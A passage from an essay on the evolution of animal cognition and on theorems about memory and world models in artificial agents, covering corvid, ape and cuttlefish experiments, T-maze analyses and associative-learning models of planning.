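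Breeders could improve the flies' learning, so the flies must have had inherited differences in how well they learned. Wild flies apparently haven't evolved to learn better because the benefit wouldn't outweigh the drawbacks. But those drawbacks are larger in some species than in others. *What are the costs of learning* (2019) reports that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as other wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their descendants gradually lost the advantage once the experimenters stopped selecting for it. Where better learning is linked to a shorter life, the same genes might affect both, so the link need not mean that the brain is using up energy that the body needs.

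Fast learning may not be an advantage in the wild. *The quick are the dead* (2018) reports that, among pheasants tested and then released, those that had been slow to give up a learned association when it stopped being correct survived longer. A bird that quickly abandons what it has learned could be worse off where the old lesson is usually still right.

These experiments fit the view that an agent's environment determines which abilities are worth having. They also make it harder to argue that nearly every agent should want better thinking as a means to its ends. Animals often lose mental abilities that are no longer worth keeping, and Bostrom's sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled, is an extreme case.

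### How separate are the separate origins?

Corvids, parrots, apes and dolphins are the usual vertebrate examples of complex cognition, and cephalopods make a fifth case. Researchers have made similar claims for other animals, such as hyenas and dogs, but the list is short even with these included, which limits what anyone can learn about causes. If ten related monkey species inherited large brains and a varied diet from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. With about five independent origins and at least as many proposed causes, several explanations will fit equally well.

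The choice of species for experiments makes this worse. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues found that researchers had tested only eight species of corvid and parrot for the ability to wait for a better reward. Most of the eight live in groups, so comparing them reveals little about whether group life matters.

Osvath and colleagues use *convergence* in a narrow sense, for similar results that evolved from different underlying structures, such as the wings of insects and birds. In *parallel evolution*, two lineages separately evolve a similar result from a structure that both inherited. Birds and bats, for example, separately evolved wings from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor.

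The brains of birds and mammals may be a case of parallel evolution. A region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin by much the same route as the mammalian neocortex. Its cell types and circuits also appear to match those in the layers of the neocortex, which suggests that the common ancestor had a simple version of them. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, is older still, since even fish have one. Osvath and colleagues conclude that crows and apes probably reached similar abilities by reusing the same inherited parts.

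If similar problems lead to similar abilities whatever an animal starts with, one can predict abilities from problems alone. If the abilities also depend on parts that evolved only once, by what Osvath and colleagues call a "hard step", an agent without those parts could face the same problems and never develop the abilities. Comparing crows and apes cannot settle which is true, because both have the parts. Cephalopods are a better test because they are only distantly related to vertebrates, though both inherited nerve cells and many of the same genes from their common ancestor.

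Osvath and colleagues suggest comparing how abilities develop in young animals. Similar stages would point to parallel evolution, and different stages to convergence. Such evidence is still scarce. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) found only 47 suitable papers from 20 years of research, covering 16 species. Researchers have tested whether young birds of seven corvid species can keep track of hidden objects. Birds and mammals generally pass through the same stages in such tests, though not all species reach the last. The increasing difficulty of the tests weakens this as evidence for parallel evolution, because any animal that learned to pass them all would probably pass the hardest ones last.

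### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no experiment had shown any difference in intelligence between non-human vertebrates. He thought that they all learn by forming associations, and that a species might score lower on a test because it sees the apparatus poorly, cares less about the food or finds the movement awkward. If Macphail was right, there are no differences in intelligence among these animals for the environment to explain.

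Some failures fit Macphail's argument, such as that of the crows that needed practice with human hands. In another experiment, apes had to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. They learned much faster when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

But unsuitable tests can't easily explain the whole pattern. Distantly related species tend to differ more in their senses and bodies, so a test is less likely to suit them equally. Yet crows, parrots and apes pass tests that some of their closer relatives fail. The most convincing evidence comes from comparing close relatives on two versions of a task. Corvids that store food did better than other corvids when they had to remember a place, but about the same when they had to remember a colour. If the other corvids had lacked interest or struggled with the apparatus, they should have done worse on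 both versions. Bastos and Taylor reject Macphail's conclusion but accept his warning, and recommend that researchers first give each species an easy version of a test to check that it can cope with the procedure.

The storage result also suggests that selection can improve one skill without improving others. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that skills often evolve separately, and that researchers expect them to occur together because they do in humans. Chimpanzees plan, use tools and keep track of what others can see, but most do not reliably follow a pointing finger to hidden food unless they have spent a lot of time with people. Dogs and other domesticated animals do. Wild chimpanzees compete for food and have little reason to expect others to show them where it is.

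Comparisons of individuals within a species also support this view. Dogs that do well on one test of impulse control don't consistently do well on others. When researchers gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging problems, no chicks were consistently better across all three.

The human standard also affects which species appear on the list. Researchers look for abilities that people have, and notice animals that share them. Osvath and colleagues ask whether crows, dolphins and apes would judge one another to be similar. An elephant might choose a test of smell, on which people would do badly.

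Emery and Clayton's four mental tools may be separate abilities that evolve in different combinations. Clark's nutcracker, a corvid, can remember around 10,000 places where it has stored food. But when experimenters kept reversing which place held the reward, nutcrackers did worse than pinyon jays.

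## Does broad competence require memory and a model of the world?

Clark's nutcracker evolved an excellent memory for places because it needs one to survive the winter. A stronger claim is that any agent, whatever its origin, needs memory and information about how the world works if it has to do well at enough different tasks. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim since 2025. They start with an agent that succeeds and work out what information it must have, without relying on randomly drawn goals.

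### What one remembered fact is worth

The T-maze is a classic memory test for artificial agents. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits it to Bakker (2001) and describes a simple version. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows which way to turn at the junction at the other end. The signal disappears after the first step. The agent gets 4 points for turning the correct way and loses 0.1 for turning the wrong way.

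An agent without memory sees the same junction whichever way is correct. It is right half the time, so its expected score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.95. An agent that remembers the signal scores 4 every time. If the prize were water, a charging point or a painting to photograph, remembering the signal would still raise the chance of success from 50% to 100%. The agent needs to store only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

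Memory also makes other means, such as information, worth having. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents that must take a detour to see a signal showing which arm is correct. An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. An agent with a 40% chance of losing its memory looked for longer, and one with a 70% chance went back to check when it seemed to have forgotten. An agent with no memory guessed without looking. Good's theorem covers free information, but this information requires a detour, and it is useless to an agent that can't remember it until the junction.

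Training does not always produce a useful ability. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes networks trained to imitate an expert in T-mazes of different lengths. Remembering a signal was just as important in the longer mazes, but harder to learn. The networks reliably kept a one-bit signal for up to 20 steps, but only three to six of eight training runs succeeded at 40 and 80 steps. With a two-bit signal, which has four possible values, six of eight runs succeeded at 5 steps, one at 20 and none at 40 or 80.

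An agent may also have to replace what it remembers. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Endless T-Maze, in which every corridor starts with a new signal that makes the previous one useless. An agent that retains information well could still do badly there.

### When memory adds nothing

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that an agent that can see everything relevant to its next move can do without memory only if it also knows how its environment works. In an unfamiliar environment, it may still need to remember what its earlier actions did.

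An agent can sometimes do without memory by keeping the information it needs in view. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a video game set in a room full of acid, where a column shows information the player needs. An agent without memory learned to always keep the column in sight, even when walls blocked the view from many angles. People do something similar when they leave an umbrella by the door so they don't have to remember it.

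Memory is also unnecessary if one action works in all situations that look the same. Someone who can't remember whether a door swings both ways or only away from them can push it in either case.

### Why success requires different memories

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent needs memory when situations that look the same require different actions. Suppose that two environments look identical at a place that every successful agent is likely to pass through, but no action there is good in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must then tend to arrive at that place with different memories in each.

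The proof uses the fact that an agent's choice depends on what it sees, its goal and its memory. If all three were the same in both environments, it would turn left equally often in both. Suppose instead that only its memory differs, and that it turns left 90% of the time where left is correct and 10% where left is wrong. The probabilities of its memory states in the two environments must then differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This bound holds for any kind of memory.

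Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a maze where a corridor leads to an upper and a lower arm. In one version, the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. An agent without memory that always commits to an arm succeeds half the time. The memoryless network they trained succeeded only 19% of the time, because it had received conflicting training signals about the junction and often failed to commit to an arm. Networks with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

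The researchers also tried to predict from each network's internal activity at the junction whether the controls were swapped. Their predictions were no better than chance on the first visit, but were 97% to 100% accurate after a network with memory had tried an arm and come back. The theorem applies only if an agent's overall shortfall is small compared with the loss from a wrong turn. In ForkWorld an agent can turn back and lose only a few steps, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

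One result suggests that unnecessary memory can reduce performance. When the researchers told the networks whether the controls were swapped, the network without memory succeeded every time, but a network with memory succeeded only 78% of the time.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average, even if they fail badly at some tasks. The proof treats tasks as bets. Suppose a light has a 90% chance of coming on after one sequence of events and a 10% chance after another, and both sequences end with the same view. An agent that remembers which sequence occurred can win 90% of its bets. If its memory is the same after both, it has to bet the same way each time and wins only half. An agent that wins close to 90% must therefore remember which sequence occurred.

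Nayebi also proves that if two agents with separate origins do almost perfectly on the same set of tests, and their memories make only the distinctions the tests require, then their memories match apart from the labels. This convergence comes from the shared tests, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. Real agents may also store more than they need. In the T-maze experiment, most of the successful networks kept exactly one bit of a one-bit signal, but several kept up to half a bit more.

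### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

A *world model* is information inside an agent from which one can predict the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have one if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

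The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ. For every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but assumes nothing else about how it learned or how it works inside.

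Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a stiff drawer opens when a robot pulls it. The true answer is three times in ten, but the researcher can only watch the robot's choices. The robot's goal is to pull the drawer ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one result with its first move, stepping left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".

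The researcher repeats this with r equal to 0, 1, 2 and so on. The drawer has a 38% chance of opening at most twice, so a perfect robot steps right when r is 2. It has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the robot steps left when r is 3. A perfect robot would switch at 3 only if the drawer's chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the researcher can estimate that chance from the robot's choices alone. An imperfect robot might switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

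By repeating this for every state, action and result, the researcher can estimate all the transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the drawer, with a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 11, 0.068 when n is 101, and 0.022 when n is 1,001. Cutting the error to a tenth takes goals about a hundred times as long. Raising δ to 0.9 only triples these limits, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

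Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict.

### What the theorem does not cover

Agents that care only about the next step do not need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

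Even a very competent agent may also have no information about rare events, including disasters. If an event happens 1% of the time, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the event never happening.

The theorem assumes that every state can lead to every other, which excludes death and permanent damage. The assumption fails in the museum basement, because a broken robot stays broken. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the situations in which survival matters most as a means to other goals.

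The recovered model also contains only the probabilities of each action's outcomes. If the drawer stayed shut when the robot pulled it, the model would not be enough to determine whether the drawer would have opened if the robot had pushed it at that moment instead. Nayebi proves that perfect performance on goals of this kind is not, in general, enough to answer such questions.

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a broadly competent animal has a world model, but it does not explain why crows became broadly competent and many other birds did not. Social life or uncertain food supplies could still be the reasons. Richens and colleagues go too far when they suggest that their result could make such explanations of intelligence unnecessary because simple navigation goals are enough to require a world model.

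### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The original theorem excludes agents that sometimes choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to these agents, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the drawer.

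Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot might choose between making the drawer open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. If the chance of success is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), but prefers three failures in a row (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) to one success. These two choices are only consistent with a probability of success between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals of this type, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

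The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes still defines goals by the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to observe. The goals also have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the drawer often enough. It can achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. It only needs to make the right first choice, which depends on the transition probabilities.

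Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd and that the result fails if goals are about what the agent observes. With such goals, an agent could be perfect without any information about how the world works if every state looked the same. The theorems of Nayebi and of Yamin and colleagues are more informative about partly hidden worlds because they concern what an agent has to remember from its own experience.

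### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less. Under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as a model, even if the response is the same for every state. For example, a paperweight holds papers in place the same way in any wind, but it contains no information about the wind. Nayebi's theorems exclude such cases by requiring tests with different correct answers.

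*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the theorem with a stricter result in control theory, the *internal model principle*. Under certain conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that cancels a ship's regular rocking has to be able to produce the same rhythm.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves the more modest claim that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret its internal states as suitable beliefs about its environment. The model in this interpretation need not match the true environment, and a simpler one may be more useful. On this definition, saying that an agent has a model is another way of saying that it succeeds, and doesn't explain how it does so.

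### Does the agent use the model?

A taxi driver could memorise the best first turn from every street to every destination. Anyone with the list could reconstruct a map of the city from it. But if a bridge closed, the driver would have to relearn each affected route separately, whereas a driver who used a map could cross out the bridge and replan them all. Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's choices contain the information in a model of its environment, but they say this does not show that the agent uses that model to plan.

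Better evidence that agents use memory comes from agents that had to build up information as they moved. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that could sense only their own movement and had to reach a point at a given distance and direction. Nothing in their design favoured maps. They succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments and used memories of roughly the last 1,000 steps. The researchers found maps in the agents' internal activity, along with units that responded to collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task.

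The agents also took shortcuts. This is better evidence than the maps alone, because a shortcut is a route the agent has not already taken. However, an agent might sometimes find one just by keeping track of distance and direction.

Yamin and colleagues found that one agent can succeed more often than another even when researchers can recover less of a world model from it. They trained a separate network to predict where an agent would move next from the agent's internal activity and chosen action. For one agent with a recurrent memory, the network's predictions at the junction were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing the most common result. For an agent that simply stored its last few observations and actions, the figures were 33% and 47%. Yet this second agent succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the first, so a short record of recent events was enough for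 the task.

### What scrub jays remember

A jay returning to its food store faces much the same problem as an agent in a T-maze. The ground looks the same whether the worm underneath is fresh or rotten, so the right choice depends on something the bird can no longer see.

In Clayton and Dickinson's experiment, jays hid one food in one tray and, 120 hours later, another food in a second tray. Four hours after that, they could search both trays, so one food had always been hidden for four hours and the other for 124. To choose correctly, a bird had to combine information about what it had hidden, where and when. Noticing how long ago it had last hidden food would not have helped, because that was always four hours.

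*Episodic memory in animals?* argues that the "when" is the important part, because a rat can learn "what" and "where" by simple association, as when it learns to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' ability *episodic-like memory* because episodic memory in people includes the experience of reliving an event, which no test of behaviour can detect in a bird.

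One simpler explanation is that the memory fades. A jay that strongly preferred worms might remember them well after four hours and forget them after 124. With only two trays, a bird that no longer went to the worm tray would end up at the peanut tray even if it remembered nothing about peanuts. Worsfold and colleagues therefore added two trays that the birds had not been able to use. A bird that had forgotten should search all four, while one that remembered should go to the peanut tray. But with only four birds, no result from their paired comparisons could have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

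Other experiments are stronger evidence against fading. According to *Why might animals remember?*, scrub jays can learn to search for worms after a long delay but not after a short one, which is the opposite of what fading memory would produce. They also change their searches when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate. As in the outcome-devaluation test, the birds combine two things they learned at different times. This suggests that they do more than follow a fixed rule about each tray, though the ability is still narrow and concerns stored food.

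Chimpanzees did worse on a test of this kind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that the chimpanzees found rewards by associating them with places. Magpies and black-capped chickadees, which also store food, have shown some evidence of what-where-when memory. This fits the view that storing perishable food selects for such memory. But Macphail's warning applies to the chimpanzees, since the test may have suited them badly.

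### What cuttlefish remember

Cuttlefish are a more independent comparison because they are only distantly related to jays. Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020), in *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, tested them for *source memory*, the memory of how one got a piece of information. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that few studies have tested source memory in animals.

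Nine cuttlefish learned to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, another after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. They needed an average of about 56 trials to get eight out of ten right. The experimenters then waited before putting the "see" and "smell" panels in the tank. All nine animals chose correctly after one hour, and most did after three. But when the experimenters used a shrimp instead of a crab, only five chose correctly after one hour and only three did after three hours, both no better than guessing. The animals had probably learned separate associations with the sight and smell of crab.

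In a second experiment, six cuttlefish, five of them from the first, trained with crabs, shrimps and fish, then chose correctly with an item that was new to them. Five of the six took a further test with a three-hour delay, and all five chose correctly. The chance of this by guessing was 1 in 32.

Billard and colleagues acknowledge that the animals might have chosen according to which sense they had used last, without recalling the event. The task also resembles a T-maze, with a three-hour delay in place of the corridor. A cuttlefish that had learned the rule could choose a panel as soon as it smelled the item and then remember only that choice, which would take one bit and need not include anything about the smell.

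Errors can help distinguish such explanations. *False memories in cuttlefish* reports that cuttlefish chose wrongly 20% of the time without misleading information and 50% of the time after a misleading sight. Misleading information can also distort people's memories, but the two species' errors are only partly similar. When the misleading event included a smell as well, the cuttlefish chose wrongly only 29% of the time, whereas involving more than one sense usually strengthens the effect in people.

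### Experiments that would help to settle the question

Billard and colleagues propose showing a cuttlefish one item and letting it smell another, each in a different setting, and then testing its memory of either one. An animal that relied on the sense it had used most recently would fail when tested on the earlier item. For jays, the most useful step would be to repeat the four-tray test with many more birds.

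Artificial agents allow a more direct test of whether breadth leads an agent to use a world model. Researchers could train networks to run errands in the same building, without any human text, giving some networks three errands and others three hundred. They could then block one corridor and let each network encounter the obstruction on a single errand. A network that had stored separate routes would change only that route, while one that used a map would also change its other routes through the corridor, including ones it had not tried since. Researchers could also leave the corridor open and alter the internal activity that represents it, to see whether the network detours around an obstruction that isn't there. If networks with more errands changed more of their routes in both tests, that would be good evidence that broad competence leads agents to use a world model as well as to contain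 the information for one.

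## Do animals and trained networks plan?

A competent agent's choices can contain the information in a world model even if the agent never uses that information to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By its definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the results. The robot in the museum basement would be planning if it chose between forcing the door and fetching the key by predicting where each would lead, but not if it took the key only because taking keys had been rewarded before.

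Researchers who study animals often use a looser definition. Mathias Osvath and Can Kabadayi described flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in matters for which the animal has no inborn disposition. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that an animal can meet this definition without imagining any future. Much of the dispute about apes and crows comes from this difference in definition.

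### Present hunger and future hunger

An animal that hides food or picks up a tool may be acting only on its current hunger. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can set aside a present desire to provide for a future one. Testing this requires an animal whose present and future needs differ.

Experimenters can make a jay's present appetite differ from its future needs by letting it eat its fill of one food. Amodio and colleagues describe experiments in which scrub jays and Eurasian jays preferred to store the food they would lack later, even when they had little appetite for it at the time. But these birds stored and recovered food several times. When they found food they wanted, they may have remembered storing it and learned to store it again, which requires a good memory but no prediction.

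Results from other animals are mixed. Squirrel monkeys have passed a test of this kind, while rats and rhesus monkeys appear to have failed, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*

### The room without breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) gave scrub jays only one chance to store food, so the birds could not learn from the result. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* describes the set-up. Eight jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. In the evening they got powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not store. After a night without food, each bird spent two hours in one of the end rooms. They always found breakfast in one end room and never in the other.

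On the evening of the sixth day, the birds could store food in both end rooms for the first time. They put an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*. They had already eaten, so present hunger does not easily explain the difference. In another version, one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other offered kibble, and the jays preferred to store in each room the food they had not found there. This version is useful because the birds had not gone hungry in either room.

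The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation. Jays may tend to spread each kind of food widely, which would limit what a thief could take from any one place. A jay with this tendency would put nuts where it had found no nuts, whatever it expected the next morning. Similarly, wild American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them.

Amodio and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with nine Eurasian jays. For nine days, each bird visited three rooms in rotation while two foods alternated from day to day. A room might therefore have peanuts on days 1 and 7 and macadamia nuts on day 4. A bird that balances the foods in each room should store macadamias there, because it has found them there less often. But the room would have macadamias on the bird's next visit, on day 10, so a bird planning for that visit should store peanuts.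 The jays spread their food about evenly over the rooms, which fits neither prediction, and did so again in a second experiment that compared food with no food. This is weak evidence against planning, because predicting day 10 requires combining a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle.

Canada jays provide a more direct comparison, because researchers gave them the same test that scrub jays had passed. They stored their food where food was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub jays did. The two species may differ, or the original result, which came from only eight birds, may not be reliable. Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret, because jays have an inborn disposition to store food. Experiments with tools avoid this problem in species that do not ordinarily use them.

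### Apes and ravens that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) gave orangutans and bonobos a *spoon test*, in which an animal must choose an object that will be useful only later. The apes first learned to get food by putting a tube into an apparatus or by reaching a bottle with a hook. In the test, the experimenters blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The ape then went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any objects left behind. When the ape came back, it could use the tool if it had taken it.

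Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar test. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to get food and to trade a person a token (a bottle cap) for food. They also had five minutes to handle the useless objects and learn that these earned no food. In some tests, the choice included a small piece of food they could eat at once. Lind gives the details of both studies.

| Animals and useful object | Delay before use | Trials | Correct by chance |
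|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, tube | 1 hour | 16 | 25% |
| Apes, tube | 14 hours | 12 | 25% |
| Apes, hook | 1 hour | 16 | 25% |
| Ravens, stone or token | 15 minutes | 14 with the stone, 36 with the token | 25% |
| Ravens, stone or token, with a small food on offer | 15 minutes | 14 with each | 20% |
| Ravens, stone or token | 17 hours | 6 with each | 25% |
| Ravens, stone or token, with a small food on offer | None | 14 with each | 20% |

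Both species of ape and the ravens chose the useful object more often than chance. The ravens did better than the apes and were almost always right when they could use the object straight away. They also tended to pass up a small piece of food for a stone or token that would get them better food.

Mulcahy and Call added a control to test whether the apes had merely learned that carrying a tool brings food. New apes got a reward for coming back with the hook, but did not have to use it. They brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call argued that the other apes, which did better, were therefore planning.

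### A learning model without foresight

Lind's rival explanation relies on conditioned reinforcement. A tool might become rewarding to an ape because it has so often come before food.

The model has two kinds of memory. One, v(S→B), is the learned value of performing behaviour B in situation S. The other, w(S), is the learned value of being in situation S. Each situation also has an inborn value, u, which is high for food and zero for a tool. When the animal performs B in S and finds itself in a new situation, S′, both memories move towards the total value of S′:

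Δv(S→B) = α₁[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α₂[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The symbol Δ means "the change in", and α₁ and α₂ are learning rates between 0 and 1. The animal then chooses among its possible behaviours with probability

P(B in S) = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′)),

where the sum is over every behaviour B′ available in S. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the behaviour with the highest learned value.

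In a spoon test, the animal takes the tool, encounters the apparatus, uses the tool and gets food. In this example, both learning rates are 0.5, the food has an inborn value of 8, and every learned value starts at 0.

- On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that is still worth nothing, so the value of taking it stays at 0. Using the tool then leads to food, which raises the value of the apparatus to 0.5 × 8 = 4.
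- On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus worth 4, so the value of taking it rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2. The apparatus rises to 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6.
- On the third trial, the value of taking the tool rises to 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4, and the apparatus rises to 7.

The last column of this table uses the choice rule with β set to 1.

| After trial | Value of the apparatus | Value of taking the tool | Chance of choosing the tool over three worthless objects |
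|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 95% |

Taking the tool never brings food directly. The tool gets its value from the apparatus, which gets its value from the food. The model does not store the fact that the apparatus comes after the tool, so the animal cannot look ahead to the apparatus.

The same process can produce what looks like self-control. If a small food with a learned value of 2 is also available after the third trial, the animal still takes the tool 84% of the time and the food 11%. Without w, the tool's value would stay at 0 after any number of trials, and the animal would choose the small food about 65% of the time.

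### How well the simulations match

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, with the same learning rates and rewards in both. The simulated apes improved over the two tube tests and got worse when the useful object changed to a hook, as the real apes did. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, mainly because they had more training, including 35 practice exchanges with the token, and had learned that the other objects were useless. They were nearly perfect when there was no delay, because every correct choice could then lead straight to food. The version without w matched neither study.

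Long delays hardly affect these simulations because the learned values are long-term memories. On this model, a raven that waits 17 hours to use a stone needs no more ability than one that waits 15 minutes, so the length of the wait is poor evidence of planning.

The simulations do not match the experiments exactly. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and the simulated apes brought back the hook more often than the real apes did in Mulcahy and Call's control. Lind suggests that the ravens benefited from long experience with people and objects, and that the connection between hook and reward was unclear to the apes. Both suggestions are plausible, but Lind made them after seeing the results. The simulations show that learned value could produce the main patterns, but not that it did so in the real animals. Lind concludes that one cannot rule it out.

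An experiment with children makes the explanation more credible. The children saw a problem, then chose between two objects that had both been valuable before, only one of which could solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. If they cannot choose correctly between two valuable objects, an animal that picks a valuable object over several worthless ones may not be planning either.

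### Results that the model explains less easily

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed a test to meet this objection in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team brought together researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, and they preregistered the design. They taught crows to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to operate a food dispenser. All three tools had led to food, so a crow could not identify the right one by its high learned value alone.

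In each trial, a crow looked at one baited apparatus for a minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it could not see the apparatus. Five minutes later, it chose among a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. After another ten minutes, it could return to the apparatus. The crows learned this routine with only the tube. They had to take the stick when the tube contained meat, but when it contained only apple, one of the five choices was meat and they had to take the meat. The test then used the platform and the dispenser for five trials each.

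Nine crows entered training and four reached the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their ten trials, where guessing would average 2. A crow guessing among all five objects would get at least seven right in only about one in 1,200 tests. The crows may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, but a crow guessing among the three tools would still get at least seven right in only about one in 50 tests.

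In Lind's simulations, each tool has a value that does not depend on which apparatus the animal saw earlier. Crows that chose this way would have kept taking the stick, which had brought them the most food during the routine. Instead, three of the four crows changed tools to suit the apparatus.

A richer version of the model could explain this by treating the crow's memory of the apparatus as part of its situation. The crow had used stones on the platform in training, so remembering the platform might make the stone more attractive without the crow predicting what would happen ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude this kind of learning. The two test conditions also alternated, so a crow that avoided whichever tool had worked last time would have scored well. But the crows did not improve over the ten trials, so they would have needed this habit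 almost from the start.

Chimpanzees pose the opposite problem for the model. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) describes an earlier study in which chimpanzees learned to exchange a token for food and earned a great deal of food this way. They stopped collecting the token when the researchers introduced a delay between choosing it and exchanging it, although the same chimpanzees succeeded with tools. If learned value alone controlled their choices, they should have taken the token every time.

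Osvath and Persson then tested two chimpanzees and two orangutans that often exchanged things with people. After 5 to 14 practice trials each, the apes reliably traded a strip of metal for a piece of banana. Both species could then select the strip for a later exchange. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the social side of trading than with time. That failure is hard to explain by value alone, but it is not evidence of planning, since a chimpanzee that planned its trades would also have taken the token.

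The model does not cover the scrub jays in the breakfast experiment. They had never stored food in either room, so they had no learned value for doing so, and the model does not include changing appetites. Lind acknowledges this and expects inborn dispositions to play a large part in caching.

Outcome devaluation is a more general difficulty for Lind's model. Rats trained to press a lever for food press less after they learn to dislike the food. In Lind's equations, the value of pressing changes only when the rat presses and something follows, so the new dislike could not affect the first press of the test. Rats therefore use some information about results that the model lacks. This does not show that apes or ravens plan, but it does mean that Lind's model is not the only alternative to planning.

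### Plans in a network that learned to push boxes

Lind points out that programs that learn from reward have beaten people at Go and chess, and asks why biologists doubt that such learning can explain clever behavior in animals. But those programs also search ahead through possible moves, using a procedure their designers supplied, so a network without such a procedure is a better comparison.

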